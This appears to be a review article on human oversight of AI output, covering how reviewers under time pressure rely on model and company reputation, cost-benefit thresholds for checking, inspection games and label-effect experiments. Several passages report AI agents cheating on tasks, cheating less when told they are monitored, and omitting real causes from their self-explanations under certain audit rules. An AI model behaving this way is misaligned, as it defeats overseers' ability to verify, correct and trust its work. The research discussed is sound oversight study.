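# Reputation in place of verification when people review AI output under time pressure

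## What reviewing AI output involves, and what can replace it

In human oversight of AI, a person called the *overseer* checks what an AI system has produced or is about to do, then accepts, rejects or corrects it. Lawmakers and companies rely heavily on this practice, and the European Union's AI Act mandates it as a primary way of reducing risk (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). But overseers often have less time than they need to check the output properly. Some then rely on reputation instead, judging the output by which model or company produced it and how well that model or company has done before.

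Take a programmer with ten minutes to spare and a 400-line code change to review. A well-known AI model wrote the change. It arrives as a pull request, a formal request that a project take in new code, with a tidy description and a row of passing tests. *Verification* means checking the content itself, and here the reviewer would have to:

- read the issue behind the change and decide whether the code does what the issue asks, and nothing else
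- follow the logic line by line, rare inputs included
- see whether the tests exercise the risky behaviour or only the easy cases
- run the code
- trace what the change might break in distant parts of the program.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard advice to review no more than 200 lines an hour. At that pace, the change would take two hours to review, and a reviewer with ten minutes would get through about 33 lines. The limit is a rule of thumb, and even a two-hour review might miss bugs. The paper reports that in the Mozilla project, 54% of code reviews missed bugs in changes that the reviewers then approved.

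A reviewer who can't check a change in time can refuse approval until somebody has time to verify it, ask for specific evidence, or ask for a second reader. The reviewer can also write "LGTM" (looks good to me) and move on, which is common enough that code review researchers treat it as a named defect of the process. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what they typically do when part of a change is probably fine but they cannot verify it in time. For AI-written changes, 43.9% said they block the change, 28.7% ask for targeted evidence, 16.5% bring in another reviewer, and only 5.5% approve with a note of the doubt, compared with 19.8% for human-written changes.

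Those are people's accounts of their own habits, and records from code repositories suggest that review is less strict in practice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that AI agents' pull requests go without any review more often than people's do, though the gap is narrowing, and that they merge faster in every month of the data. Some of this may be because agents get simpler jobs. Still, developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) linked the volume of AI-written changes to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews. A long queue, like a deadline, creates *time pressure*, which here means any limit or workload that leaves less time than full verification needs.

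### Who reviews, and what a decision does

The programmer's approval allows a change to be merged into the shared code. Everyone who builds on that code inherits any mistakes in the change, though the team can usually remove it.

People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, have less chance to change their minds. Once they approve a request to run a command or make a payment, the agent acts, and it may be impossible to restore a deleted file or recall private data. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The person responsible for stopping the agent is often also the one who wants the task finished.

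When a clinician wrongly accepts or overrides a suggested diagnosis or treatment, the mistake affects the patient directly. Mistakes by *annotators*, people paid to rate, compare or correct model outputs, affect others indirectly, because developers use the ratings to train or evaluate models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a model towards outputs that people approve of, or that a second model fitted to people's ratings predicts they would approve of. If many annotators overrate confident prose, the trained model can produce more of it in conversations with millions of people.

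Evaluators test models and publish scores, which become part of what other overseers hear about a model. They sometimes hand the grading to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or reviews another model's output. These roles can also overlap. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a company might count its users' approvals as signs of success and train on them, in which case a tired user who clicks yes is working as an unpaid annotator.

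### Three families of cue

A *cue* is a feature that a person can read faster than the content and takes as a sign of the content's quality. The quickest cue to read is the *source label*, which states where an output came from, such as a model's name, a company's name, or just "AI" or "human". A label can lower trust in an output as well as raise it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of respondents reported lower initial trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones, and 10.9% reported higher trust.

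A record of past performance takes longer to learn. An overseer may get it from their own dealings with the model, from colleagues or from a published score. Among the same respondents, 77.9% said that a human author's track record shapes their trust in a change. For AI-written changes, 57.5% named the expertise of the person who prompted the tool, and 32.3% named the tool's reputation. These figures are self-reported, and people may not know what actually sways them.

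The remaining family is style, which includes fluency, length, a confident tone, neat formatting and the presence of citations. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models can state fabrications as fluently and confidently as facts, so readers confuse polish with reliability.

*Reputation* is what an overseer believes about a model or its maker before looking at the present output. It includes the source label, which brings the belief to mind, and the record, which the belief should rest on. Style is a different shortcut because it is part of the output itself. *Blind review*, in which the overseer judges an output without being told who or what produced it, removes the name and the record attached to it but leaves the confident prose. A new model can also write smoothly before it has any record.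 In ordinary use the two shortcuts tend to act together, since famous models also write well, and a reviewer who approves a change may not know whether reputation or style persuaded them.

Passing tests are a borderline case. They are evidence about the content if they cover the risky behaviour, but closer to a cue if the model also wrote the tests and nobody has read them. In the Rahman survey, 65.0% of the reviewers said they run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic in AI-written changes, and 15.0% said they trust the output if the tests pass.

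### Names for the errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking and weighing other information. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. For example, a reviewer approves an unsafe function because the model's description lists it as safe. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a reviewer checks the two risks listed in the description, finds them handled, and never looks for a third that the description omitted.

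*Overreliance* is narrower and easier to count. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. Their definition covers both accepting wrong output and delegating work that a person should have kept, but researchers usually measure the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Each wrong output that a reviewer judges correct is a *false positive*.

Suppose a model writes 100 changes and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who approves 8 of the 20 has an overreliance rate of 40%. A reviewer who approves all 100 unread has a rate of 100%, even though 80 of those approvals were right. A reviewer who rejects everything has a rate of 0% but also rejects 80 good changes. A high rate therefore doesn't prove bad judgment unless we also know roughly how much time and effort checking would have taken.

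### Judging by cues and judging by content

Social psychologists studied shortcuts of this kind in research on persuasion decades before language models. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through a message's arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule, such as that experts can usually be believed. Such rules save effort, but Chaiken expected people who use them to accept some conclusions they would have rejected after scrutiny and to reject some they should have accepted.

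In her first experiment, students read a message from a likable or an unlikable speaker who gave either six arguments or two. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likability had no detectable effect on them. Those who expected to discuss something else were swayed by likability, with no detectable effect of the number of arguments. The contrast between the two groups was statistically weak. A second experiment, with 80 students, supported it better, though the difference was clear only among students with little at stake. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) reports an experiment on credibility, which is closer to reputation than likability is. Readers who thought their task unimportant formed their attitudes from the source's credibility alone, however strong or weak the arguments were.

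Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, from the same period, similarly distinguishes a central route to persuasion, through the arguments, from a peripheral route, through surface features. Petty (2020) presents thinking as a continuum, with personal relevance increasing it and distraction reducing it. Chaiken's theory differs in allowing both kinds of judgment to happen at once, as *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) explains. A rival account, the Unimodel, drops the division and treats arguments and cues as the same sort of evidence. This view has some merit, because the number of arguments counted as content in Chaiken's experiments but is also a standard example of a peripheral cue. A long AI answer with many points could therefore persuade in either way.

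A hurried reviewer also differs from Chaiken's indifferent students, because the reviewer may care a great deal but lack the time. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) explain that careful thinking requires ability as well as motivation, and that ability includes having enough knowledge and time, while a communicator's credentials remain easy to use without either. But the 1980 experiments varied only how much people cared, not how long they had, so they don't show how a deadline affects an expert.

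### Where reputation fits in theories of trust

*Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload and time also matter. An overseer can doubt a model and still accept its output because the shift is ending. According to the review, trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex for a full understanding to be practical. That fairly describes the situation of a reviewer with ten minutes to check 400 lines.

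People can base their trust in a system on what it does and has done (performance), how it works (process) or why its designers built it (purpose). A track record is information about performance. Reputation and gossip lead people to trust agents they have never dealt with, and institutions can do the same. For example, people trust an engineer they have just met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, people may trust a model's name because they trust its maker.

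Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's level of trust and the system's real capability. They define specificity as how well trust follows differences between the system's functions, and changes over time. Trust based on reputation is weak on specificity because one name covers everything the model does. A model may deserve its reputation for routine web code but not for code that handles simultaneous payments, and a company can change the model while keeping the name.

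Researchers also divide trust by its origin. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines, situational trust varies with the circumstances, and learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. Reputation is a source of learned trust, while time pressure is part of the situation, so a reviewer could rely on the same reputation to a different degree when rushed.

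### The chain of claims

The worry about reputation in hurried review is a chain of five claims:

1. Overseers have less time than verification needs.
2. So they check less.
3. So they judge by cues.
4. So wrong outputs pass.
5. So someone can profit by improving the cues instead of the work.

Any step in this argument can fail. Reviewers who run out of time may block the change, as many in the Rahman survey say they do, in which case cues don't affect the decision. Cues may also be accurate enough that few wrong outputs get through. And people can profit from a cue only if it is easier to produce than the quality it stands for. This is plainly true of a confident tone but much less clearly true of a long, honest record.

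The last claim doesn't require anyone to intend harm either. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired overseers approve fluent explanations, developers treat the approvals as success, and training produces more fluent explanations. They have not measured it. Most experiments address one step at a time. For example, swapping the names on two outputs without a time limit tests whether people judge by the label, but not whether a deadline would make them do so more.

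## When relying on a reputation is reasonable

A reviewer with more output than time has to let some of it through unread. Whether that is a mistake depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, and on what a check would cost and save. Call the probability of an error p, the chance that a check finds it d, the loss from an error that passes L, and the cost of checking c. A reviewer who skips the check loses pL on average. A reviewer who checks pays c and still suffers the errors that the check misses, which comes to c + p(1 − d)L. Checking is therefore cheaper when

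p · d · L > c

and the threshold is p* = c/(dL). A check pays if the error rate is above the threshold and wastes time if it is below. Reputation matters because it supplies the reviewer's estimate of p before they have read anything.

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 70% of errors, and each uncaught error takes 120 minutes to repair. Checking then saves time on average only if the error rate is above 5/(0.7 × 120), or about 6%.

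| True error rate | Average cost of skipping | Average cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| 8% | 9.6 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| 10% | 12.0 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

A reputation is accurate enough to rely on if it puts the model on the correct side of the threshold for checking. A reviewer should skip the check if they believe the model errs 2% of the time, and make it if they believe the rate is 10%. If a model believed to err 2% of the time really errs 8% of the time, the reviewer keeps skipping and spends an average of 9.6 minutes per output instead of 7.9, which wastes about 86 minutes over 50 outputs. If the true rate were 5%, skipping would be right even though the reputation would still be badly wrong.

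The same reasoning applies to deeper checks. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the condition for chains of AI agents: a further level of checking is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents is greater than the resources it uses. Suppose a 30-minute check finds 95% of errors. For a model that errs 10% of the time, the extra 25 minutes of checking would save only 3 minutes on average, so the reviewer should stop at the quick check.

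A reviewer can also reject the output unread and redo the work by hand, which might take 20 minutes. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act on stored information, shows that a check is useful only if its result could change the decision. With a 10% error rate and a check that finds 70% of errors and raises no false alarms, about 3% of the outputs that pass are still wrong. If an error would lose the reviewer more than about 620 minutes, redoing the work is better than accepting an output that passed the check. The reviewer should then reject the output without checking it, or find a better check.

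### What a time budget changes

When review time is fixed, each check leaves less time for checking other outputs. Suppose a reviewer has one hour for 40 outputs. Twelve come from a model that errs 20% of the time, twelve from one that errs 10%, and sixteen from the one that errs 2%. Without a time limit, the reviewer would check all 24 outputs from the two weaker models, which would take two hours.

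In one hour they can make 12 checks. Each check on the 20% model saves 16.8 minutes of expected loss, and each check on the 10% model saves 8.4, so the whole hour should go to the 20% model. Checking an output from the 10% model now means giving up a check that would save 16.8 minutes, so the error rate needed to justify a check rises from 6% to 20%. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same policy for groups of AI workers that vote on an answer. When the number of checks is fixed and they all use equal resources, the checks with the largest gains should come first.

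So the reviewer who accepts the 10% model's output without checking it is using the hour well. Whoever set the time limit made the mistake, because the twelve skipped checks would have taken 60 minutes and saved the team about 101.

### Cues as evidence

After seeing a cue, a reviewer should multiply the prior odds that the output is correct by the cue's *likelihood ratio*, which is how common the cue is among correct outputs divided by how common it is among wrong ones. If the prior odds are 4:1 and the cue is three times as common among correct outputs, the new odds are 12:1. If the cue is equally common among both, the odds stay at 4:1, even if the cue feels reassuring.

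Odds of 12:1 mean an error rate of 7.7%, which is still above the 6% threshold, so the reviewer in the example should check the output. The cue would have to be about four times as common in correct outputs as in incorrect ones to justify skipping the check. Reviewers also can't multiply the ratios of two cues that always appear together. If every confident answer is also neatly formatted, the formatting adds no further evidence that the answer is correct.

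Reputation is also limited as evidence because it applies equally to all of a model's outputs. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) studies systems that use a quick score to decide whether to accept an answer, reject it or send it to a more demanding check. If the scores are calibrated, so that answers scored 80% are right 80% of the time, the best policy is to reject below one threshold, accept above another and check in between. But a score that always equals the model's average success rate is perfectly calibrated and can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A reputation is that kind of score, so it can help a reviewer choose between two models but not decide which of one model's fifty outputs to open.

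Scores that vary with the answer can save a lot of checking. Kiyani and colleagues' method solved 43.1% of Sudoku puzzles with 2.87 resource-intensive checks per puzzle, while checking every step solved 44.2% with 5.32. The method saved less checking on the hardest mathematics problems, where the lightweight scores were less decisive.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much AI output reviewers had to check in document work in regulated finance. When the tool stated no confidence, they had to check everything because they had no basis for choosing what to skip. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share to review fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. For summaries of real filings, though, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right claims from wrong ones.

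### Why cues wear out

The likelihood ratio can change. Suppose neat citations appear in 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a ratio of 3. If developers then train every model to add citations, and they appear in 95% of both correct and wrong answers, the ratio falls to 1. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that some signals of quality remain informative because they are easier for able people to send than for others. Once anyone can easily send a signal, it no longer distinguishes able people from others.

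Hiring offers good evidence of this. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, tailored proposals predicted successful work, and employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring about as much as a $26 lower bid. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker completed the job.

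In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same platform when it introduced an AI writing tool. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 51.8%, including for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which was which. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. This seems sensible, because a work history is harder to fake than a letter. But a cue that is hard to fake can still carry little information, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

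A cue that usually indicates quality can even come to indicate the opposite. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without language models, but a lower chance among papers that showed signs of their use. This is only a correlation, and the method for detecting AI use is imperfect. The researchers warn that editors who can no longer judge by prose may turn to authors' pedigree and affiliation, which would be another shift from style to reputation.

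### How reputation hides its own decay

A model's reputation should fall when the model gets worse, but a reviewer who trusts the model checks less of its output and so finds fewer of the errors that would lower its reputation. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong. Reviewers check 10% of the outputs at random, and they notice the error in a wrong output 70% of the time. On average, the 1,000 checked outputs contain 50 errors, of which the reviewers find 35. They therefore record errors in 0.35% of all outputs, when the true rate is about fourteen times that, and 465 wrong outputs pass.

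Someone who knew the checking rate could work out the true error rate, because 35 errors in 1,000 checks, divided by 0.7, gives 5%. People who hear only that a team had 35 problems in 10,000 outputs can't do this. The recorded error rate can also stay the same while the work gets worse. If the true error rate doubles to 10% and growing trust halves the checking rate to 5%, the recorded rate is still 0.35%.

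If errors later cause crashes or complaints, the decay doesn't stay hidden for long. Without such reports, somebody has to check outputs that look fine. Kiyani and colleagues' method sends a small random share of confidently accepted answers to the more resource-intensive check. Otherwise the system could accept almost everything and never get feedback showing that it was wrong. How many random checks a team needs depends on how rare the errors are.

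### What less checking does to the work

So far p has been a fixed property of the model, but it may depend on how much people check. The *inspection game* is the standard way to study this. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives a simple version, in which one party chooses whether to comply with a rule and the other chooses whether to inspect. The first number in each cell is the inspected party's payoff, and the second is the inspector's.

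| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector never inspects, the inspected party does better by violating. The inspector then does better by inspecting, which makes complying the better choice, and once compliance is certain, inspecting is wasted effort. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. With these payoffs, the inspected party violates a quarter of the time and the inspector inspects two thirds of the time.

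When people review AI output, the inspected party could be a company deciding how carefully to test its model. While the error rate is below the threshold c/(dL), reviewers do best to skip checking, so the company gains nothing extra from careful testing. If it then tests less carefully, errors rise until checking is worthwhile again, and the error rate settles at the threshold, which is 6% in the worked example. A model that now errs 2% of the time could therefore drift towards 6% because reviewers rightly stopped checking it.

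This can happen without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to a model that solves problems and a second model that audits it. In the paper, "incentive" means only that training makes a behaviour more likely. At equilibrium, harsher penalties for the solver reduce how often the auditor checks and leave the rate of bad answers unchanged. The researchers therefore adjusted the rewards during training as both models adapted, which cut hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52%.

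People and models follow the theory only in part. In a call-centre field experiment reported in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) found that many employees shirked when monitoring fell, but a substantial share didn't respond. AI agents vary too. In *Truthgate* (2026), a notice that it was being monitored cut one model's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 8. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), however, a hint that an auditor was present affected what some agents considered more than it affected what they did.

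*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that if the inspector can commit to a random plan, the inspected party complies as long as the inspector has inspections left. A hurried reviewer will find this hard, since skipping the next check always looks better at the time, but a team can make random checks a policy. The team also shouldn't choose what to check based only on the model's account of its work. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models omitted more of the real causes from their explanations when audits focused on the factors they reported than when audits ignored the reports.

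Economic theory gives some reason to rely on a company's reputation, because a company that wants future customers has something to lose. In a 1982 model by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, a firm gives up profit early on to protect a reputation that will earn it more later, and this motive weakens as the relationship nears its end. Bengt Holmström's work on managers' careers adds that people work hardest while others are still unsure of their ability, because one more result does little to change an opinion based on a long record. Frequent new models might therefore keep AI companies careful by keeping customers unsure. Both theories apply only if customers see the results, however, and customers may not notice errors in output they don't check. A company could also build a good record in order to exploit it later.

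### Sound economy or error

People who defend reliance can draw on research into "resource-rational" thinking, which judges a decision by how well it uses the effort available. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this research and suggest that few people worry about trusting calculators because they are highly reliable, do a narrow job and rarely cause serious harm when they fail. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, count both too much and too little trust as failures, since too little wastes useful output. In their survey of 192 people, 11% described deliberately adjusting their trust to the situation, such as relying on a chatbot for everyday questions but not for important ones.

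The opposing view is that reliance is an error because reviewers seldom know the numbers that would justify it. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and over half reported mistakes at work as a result. This doesn't show that relying was wrong, since some mistakes are worth accepting to save time. A better argument is that reviewers often don't bear the full loss. If an error wastes 120 minutes but only 30 of them are the reviewer's, the reviewer's private threshold for checking is about 24%, and they will accept unchecked output from a model that errs 10% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues add that prolonged reliance can erode skill, which lowers d and makes future checks less worthwhile.

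The two sides can accept the same rule and disagree about what to put into it. Reliance on a reputation is reasonable when:

- the record is current
- it comes from similar tasks
- errors are independent
- losses are bounded
- no adversary can exploit the trust.

A good record for an older model may not carry over to its successor. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than several newer models from the same companies. Records also transfer poorly between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write the code that serves models to users. One model in Ahuja's study was right 92.7% of the time overall but only 31.9% of the time when reconciling accounts. A reviewer who relied on the overall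 figure would expect about 7 errors in every 100 reconciliations, when the actual rate was about 68.

Independence matters because an average error rate doesn't show how errors cluster. A 2% rate could come from scattered errors, about one in every fifty outputs, or from a faulty update that makes a whole batch wrong in the same way. The check can also fail when the work does, particularly if a similar model does the checking. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* includes cases where a verifier with a normal error rate of 2% is wrong half the time, or every time, during a shared failure. If the verifier always misses the error, d is zero and the check has no value.

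Even an excellent record can't justify skipping the check when the potential loss is large enough. For the model that errs 2% of the time, the 5-minute check is worth doing once an error would be worse than losing about six hours, and a deleted database or an injured patient is easily worse than that. An attacker can also make the estimate of p unreliable by choosing the outputs that reviewers are most likely to skip, so the average error rate becomes a poor guide to the output in front of them.

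## How the name of a model or company changes judgments

Relying on a reputation is reasonable only while the reputation is roughly accurate, so it matters how strongly a name affects people's judgments when the reputation is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving groups of people the same model or output and changing only what they tell each group about its source. If the groups are otherwise alike, a difference in their judgments comes from the description.

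### One model with three descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six models to work with. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 3, 3.5 and 4. Participants first read a page giving their model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. Two of the scores came from LMArena, the kind of public ranking from which model names get much of their reputation.

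A third of the participants read a true description. Another third read about a better model from the same family (the "oversold" group), and the rest read about a worse one (the "undersold" group). Someone might therefore use GPT-3.5 in the belief that it was GPT-5, or the other way round. These were the average ratings before anyone had used the model:

| Description | Perceived intelligence (1–7) | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) |
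|---|---|---|
| Better than the real model | 5.46 | 4.21 |
| True | 5.33 | 4.05 |
| Worse than the real model | 4.79 | 3.96 |

The oversold group rated intelligence 0.66 standard deviations higher than the undersold group did, which is a fairly large effect for one page of text. Most of the gap came from underselling. An unflattering description lowered the rating by 0.54 points compared with a true one, while a flattering description raised it by only 0.13.

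Participants then did three tasks with the model. They wrote prompts to recreate a target image, drafted a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny acronyms from sets of letters. Afterwards the undersold group had a higher opinion of their model than before, and the oversold group had a lower one. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but didn't close. The main text doesn't include the average ratings after use or a test of the remaining gap, so it's hard to say how large that gap was.

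People raised their opinion of the model if it had met their expectations or if they had become more confident in working with it. The quality of the work they produced was not detectably related to how their opinion changed. So if two people got the same decent draft, the one who had expected less could end up with a better opinion of the model.

The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, although better models did lead to better work. GPT-5 scored the work, and it agreed with human raters about as weakly as they agreed with each other (a correlation of about 0.3 in both cases). With scores this noisy, the study could have missed a small effect.

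On the acronym task, the oversold group's submissions were closer to the model's own wording, with an average similarity score of 0.32 compared with 0.17 for the undersold group, on a scale where 1 is an exact copy. The difference suggests deference, but some of it may come from the models themselves, because the two groups mostly used different ones. The best model in a family can't be oversold and the worst can't be undersold, so 36 of the 54 oversold participants had a bottom-tier model and 36 of the 54 undersold participants had a top-tier one.

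The experiment had no tight time limit, and participants had to spend at least five minutes on each task. They were making something with the model, not looking for errors in its output or deciding whether to accept it. Morabito and colleagues explain that when people take advice, their trust determines whether a wrong answer gets through, so a change in trust almost automatically changes the result. They contrast this with joint work, where the model produces the text however much the user admires it. The unchanged quality therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on reviewers to catch mistakes.

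### Placebo effects

A placebo effect is a benefit that patients get from believing in a treatment with no active ingredient. Thomas Kosch and colleagues found something similar with AI in 2023. They told people, falsely, that an adaptive AI system was helping them with word puzzles. People who believed this expected to do better, and they still believed it after finishing the puzzles. In the same year, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave people the same chatbot but described its motives differently. People who were told that it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy.

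A model's description can also make people less satisfied with it. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) had 365 people choose between a large language model and a smaller one that uses less energy. Displaying the energy use multiplied the odds of choosing the small model by more than 12. People who chose it wrote prompts much like everyone else's, but they were less satisfied and rated the model's quality lower. Klesel and Messer interpret this as a placebo effect. The evidence is weaker than in Morabito's experiment because participants picked their own model, and those who picked the small one may already have differed from the others.

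Neither of these 2026 experiments measured whether people follow wrong advice. Older research comes closer by testing whether a stated accuracy figure changes how much people follow a model. In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach asked people to predict whether speed daters would want to see each other again. After making a prediction, people saw a model's prediction and could change their own. They followed the model more when they had been told it was more accurate, but the stated figure mattered less once they had seen how well the model actually did.

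That last result is encouraging for people who get prompt feedback, as Yin's participants did. But a hurried code reviewer may not learn of a missed bug for months, and until then has nothing to compare with the advertised figure.

### The company behind the model

Most of the descriptions so far were about capability, but a company's name can also affect what people believe about its intentions. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested this with 403 American adults and two invented names. Half read that their chatbot was "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, and half read that it was "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. All of them actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against their opinion on government surveillance or social media for three rounds.

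Before the conversation, participants rated the supposedly Chinese model lower on integrity and concern for users (d = 0.26) but the same on competence. The conversation moved people towards the chatbot's position by about 10 points out of 100 on average, and the label made no detectable difference to how far they moved. The data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect on persuasion as if it had one.

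So people can distrust a company and still accept its model's output. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. But both companies were fictional and had no record, so the experiment tested associations with a country more than a reputation for good work. It also measured persuasion about social media, which is different from missing an error in a calculation.

People may trust a chatbot more when it carries the name of a familiar institution. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed students and employees at a German university that offers its own chatbot. The university had taken a pre-trained model and changed mainly the interface, adding its logo and colours. The 116 respondents who used both this chatbot and ChatGPT reported trusting the university's chatbot more and noticing fewer hallucinations in it.

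The two products differed in more than their logos, so the logo may not explain the results. ChatGPT showed a permanent warning about mistakes below the text box, while the university's chatbot showed its warning only on the login page. Users of the university's chatbot may have noticed fewer hallucinations because nothing reminded them to look while they were chatting. The university had also arranged different privacy protections. A survey can't separate these influences. Measuring the logo's effect would require an experiment that changed nothing else.

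### Trust in famous assistants

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most. For Gemini, the figure was 60%. Zou suggests that both benefit from the fame of OpenAI and Google. Claude had the largest difference in the survey between non-users (41%) and users (76%).

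ChatGPT's 54% is barely above what random choice would produce. Respondents knew of about six of the eight assistants on average, so a person who picked three of those at random would include any particular one about half the time. The survey also described trust in terms of handling data responsibly, so a high ranking doesn't mean people expected accurate answers. "Non-users" of an assistant were people who had not used it in the past month, so some may have tried it earlier.

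A survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh seems to contradict the idea that reputation matters. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked the students to rate ChatGPT on seven qualities and used the ratings to predict overall trust. Perceived expertise was a strong predictor, but reputation added nothing to the prediction once the other six qualities were included (coefficient −0.01, p = .954).

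On its own, though, reputation was correlated with higher trust (0.23). Perhaps a good reputation leads people to believe that a model is expert, and this belief leads them to trust it. An analysis that accounts for perceived expertise would then find no separate effect of reputation, even though the trust began with reputation. The survey can't show whether this happened.

The students also had plenty of experience, since 75 of them used ChatGPT more than once a week. A name plausibly matters most to people who know little else about a model. This would make the two surveys compatible, and it fits Yin's finding that a stated accuracy figure matters less after people have watched the model work. Names may still influence experienced overseers, because they regularly meet new models and new kinds of task.

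### Why the label "AI" can lower trust

The label "AI" alone reminds readers of a whole category of systems, including weak ones they used years ago. Experiments usually compare it with a human author, often an expert, whom readers may credit with training, care and responsibility. The "AI" label can therefore lower trust even if a famous model's name would raise it. Most respondents in the Rahman survey trusted code less when it was written by AI.

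Earlier research on forecasts suggests that the effect also depends on the task and on what people have seen. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. They called this *algorithm aversion*. But in 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people making numerical estimates gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

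An AI label usually lowers the ratings of written answers from language models. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 40 people without medical training read answers to health questions while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Human professionals had written some of the answers and GPT-4o the others. The researchers labelled each answer as human or AI regardless of its actual source.

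Participants trusted answers labeled as human slightly more than answers labeled as AI, with average scores of 3.80 and 3.67 on a 5-point scale. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. But they trusted the answers GPT-4o had actually written more than the professionals' answers, with average scores of 3.85 and 3.62.

Eye tracking showed that participants looked more often at the label when it was "human" and more often at the answer itself when the label was "AI". An unfavourable label may therefore have prompted them to examine the content more closely. However, looking at a text isn't the same as checking it, and these participants had no time limit. A reader with 30 seconds might be just as suspicious but have no time to check.

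Other experiments also found that people favor text labeled as human-written. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judged which passages better matched a literary style. They chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were true and 61.5% of the time when the researchers had swapped them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments, participants trusted text labeled "human" more than text labeled "AI". They also trusted text labeled "human + AI" more than text labeled "AI", but a label that credited an AI with human assistance made no detectable difference.

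Telling people which answers came from an AI doesn't always change which kind they prefer. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* (2025) reports a field experiment in which 846 people chose between human and AI answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. Showing some participants who had written each answer raised their odds of choosing the human one by only about 12%, and people still preferred the AI answers overall. For someone who would otherwise choose the human answer 40% of the time, that is an increase to about 43%, a much smaller change than the title suggests.

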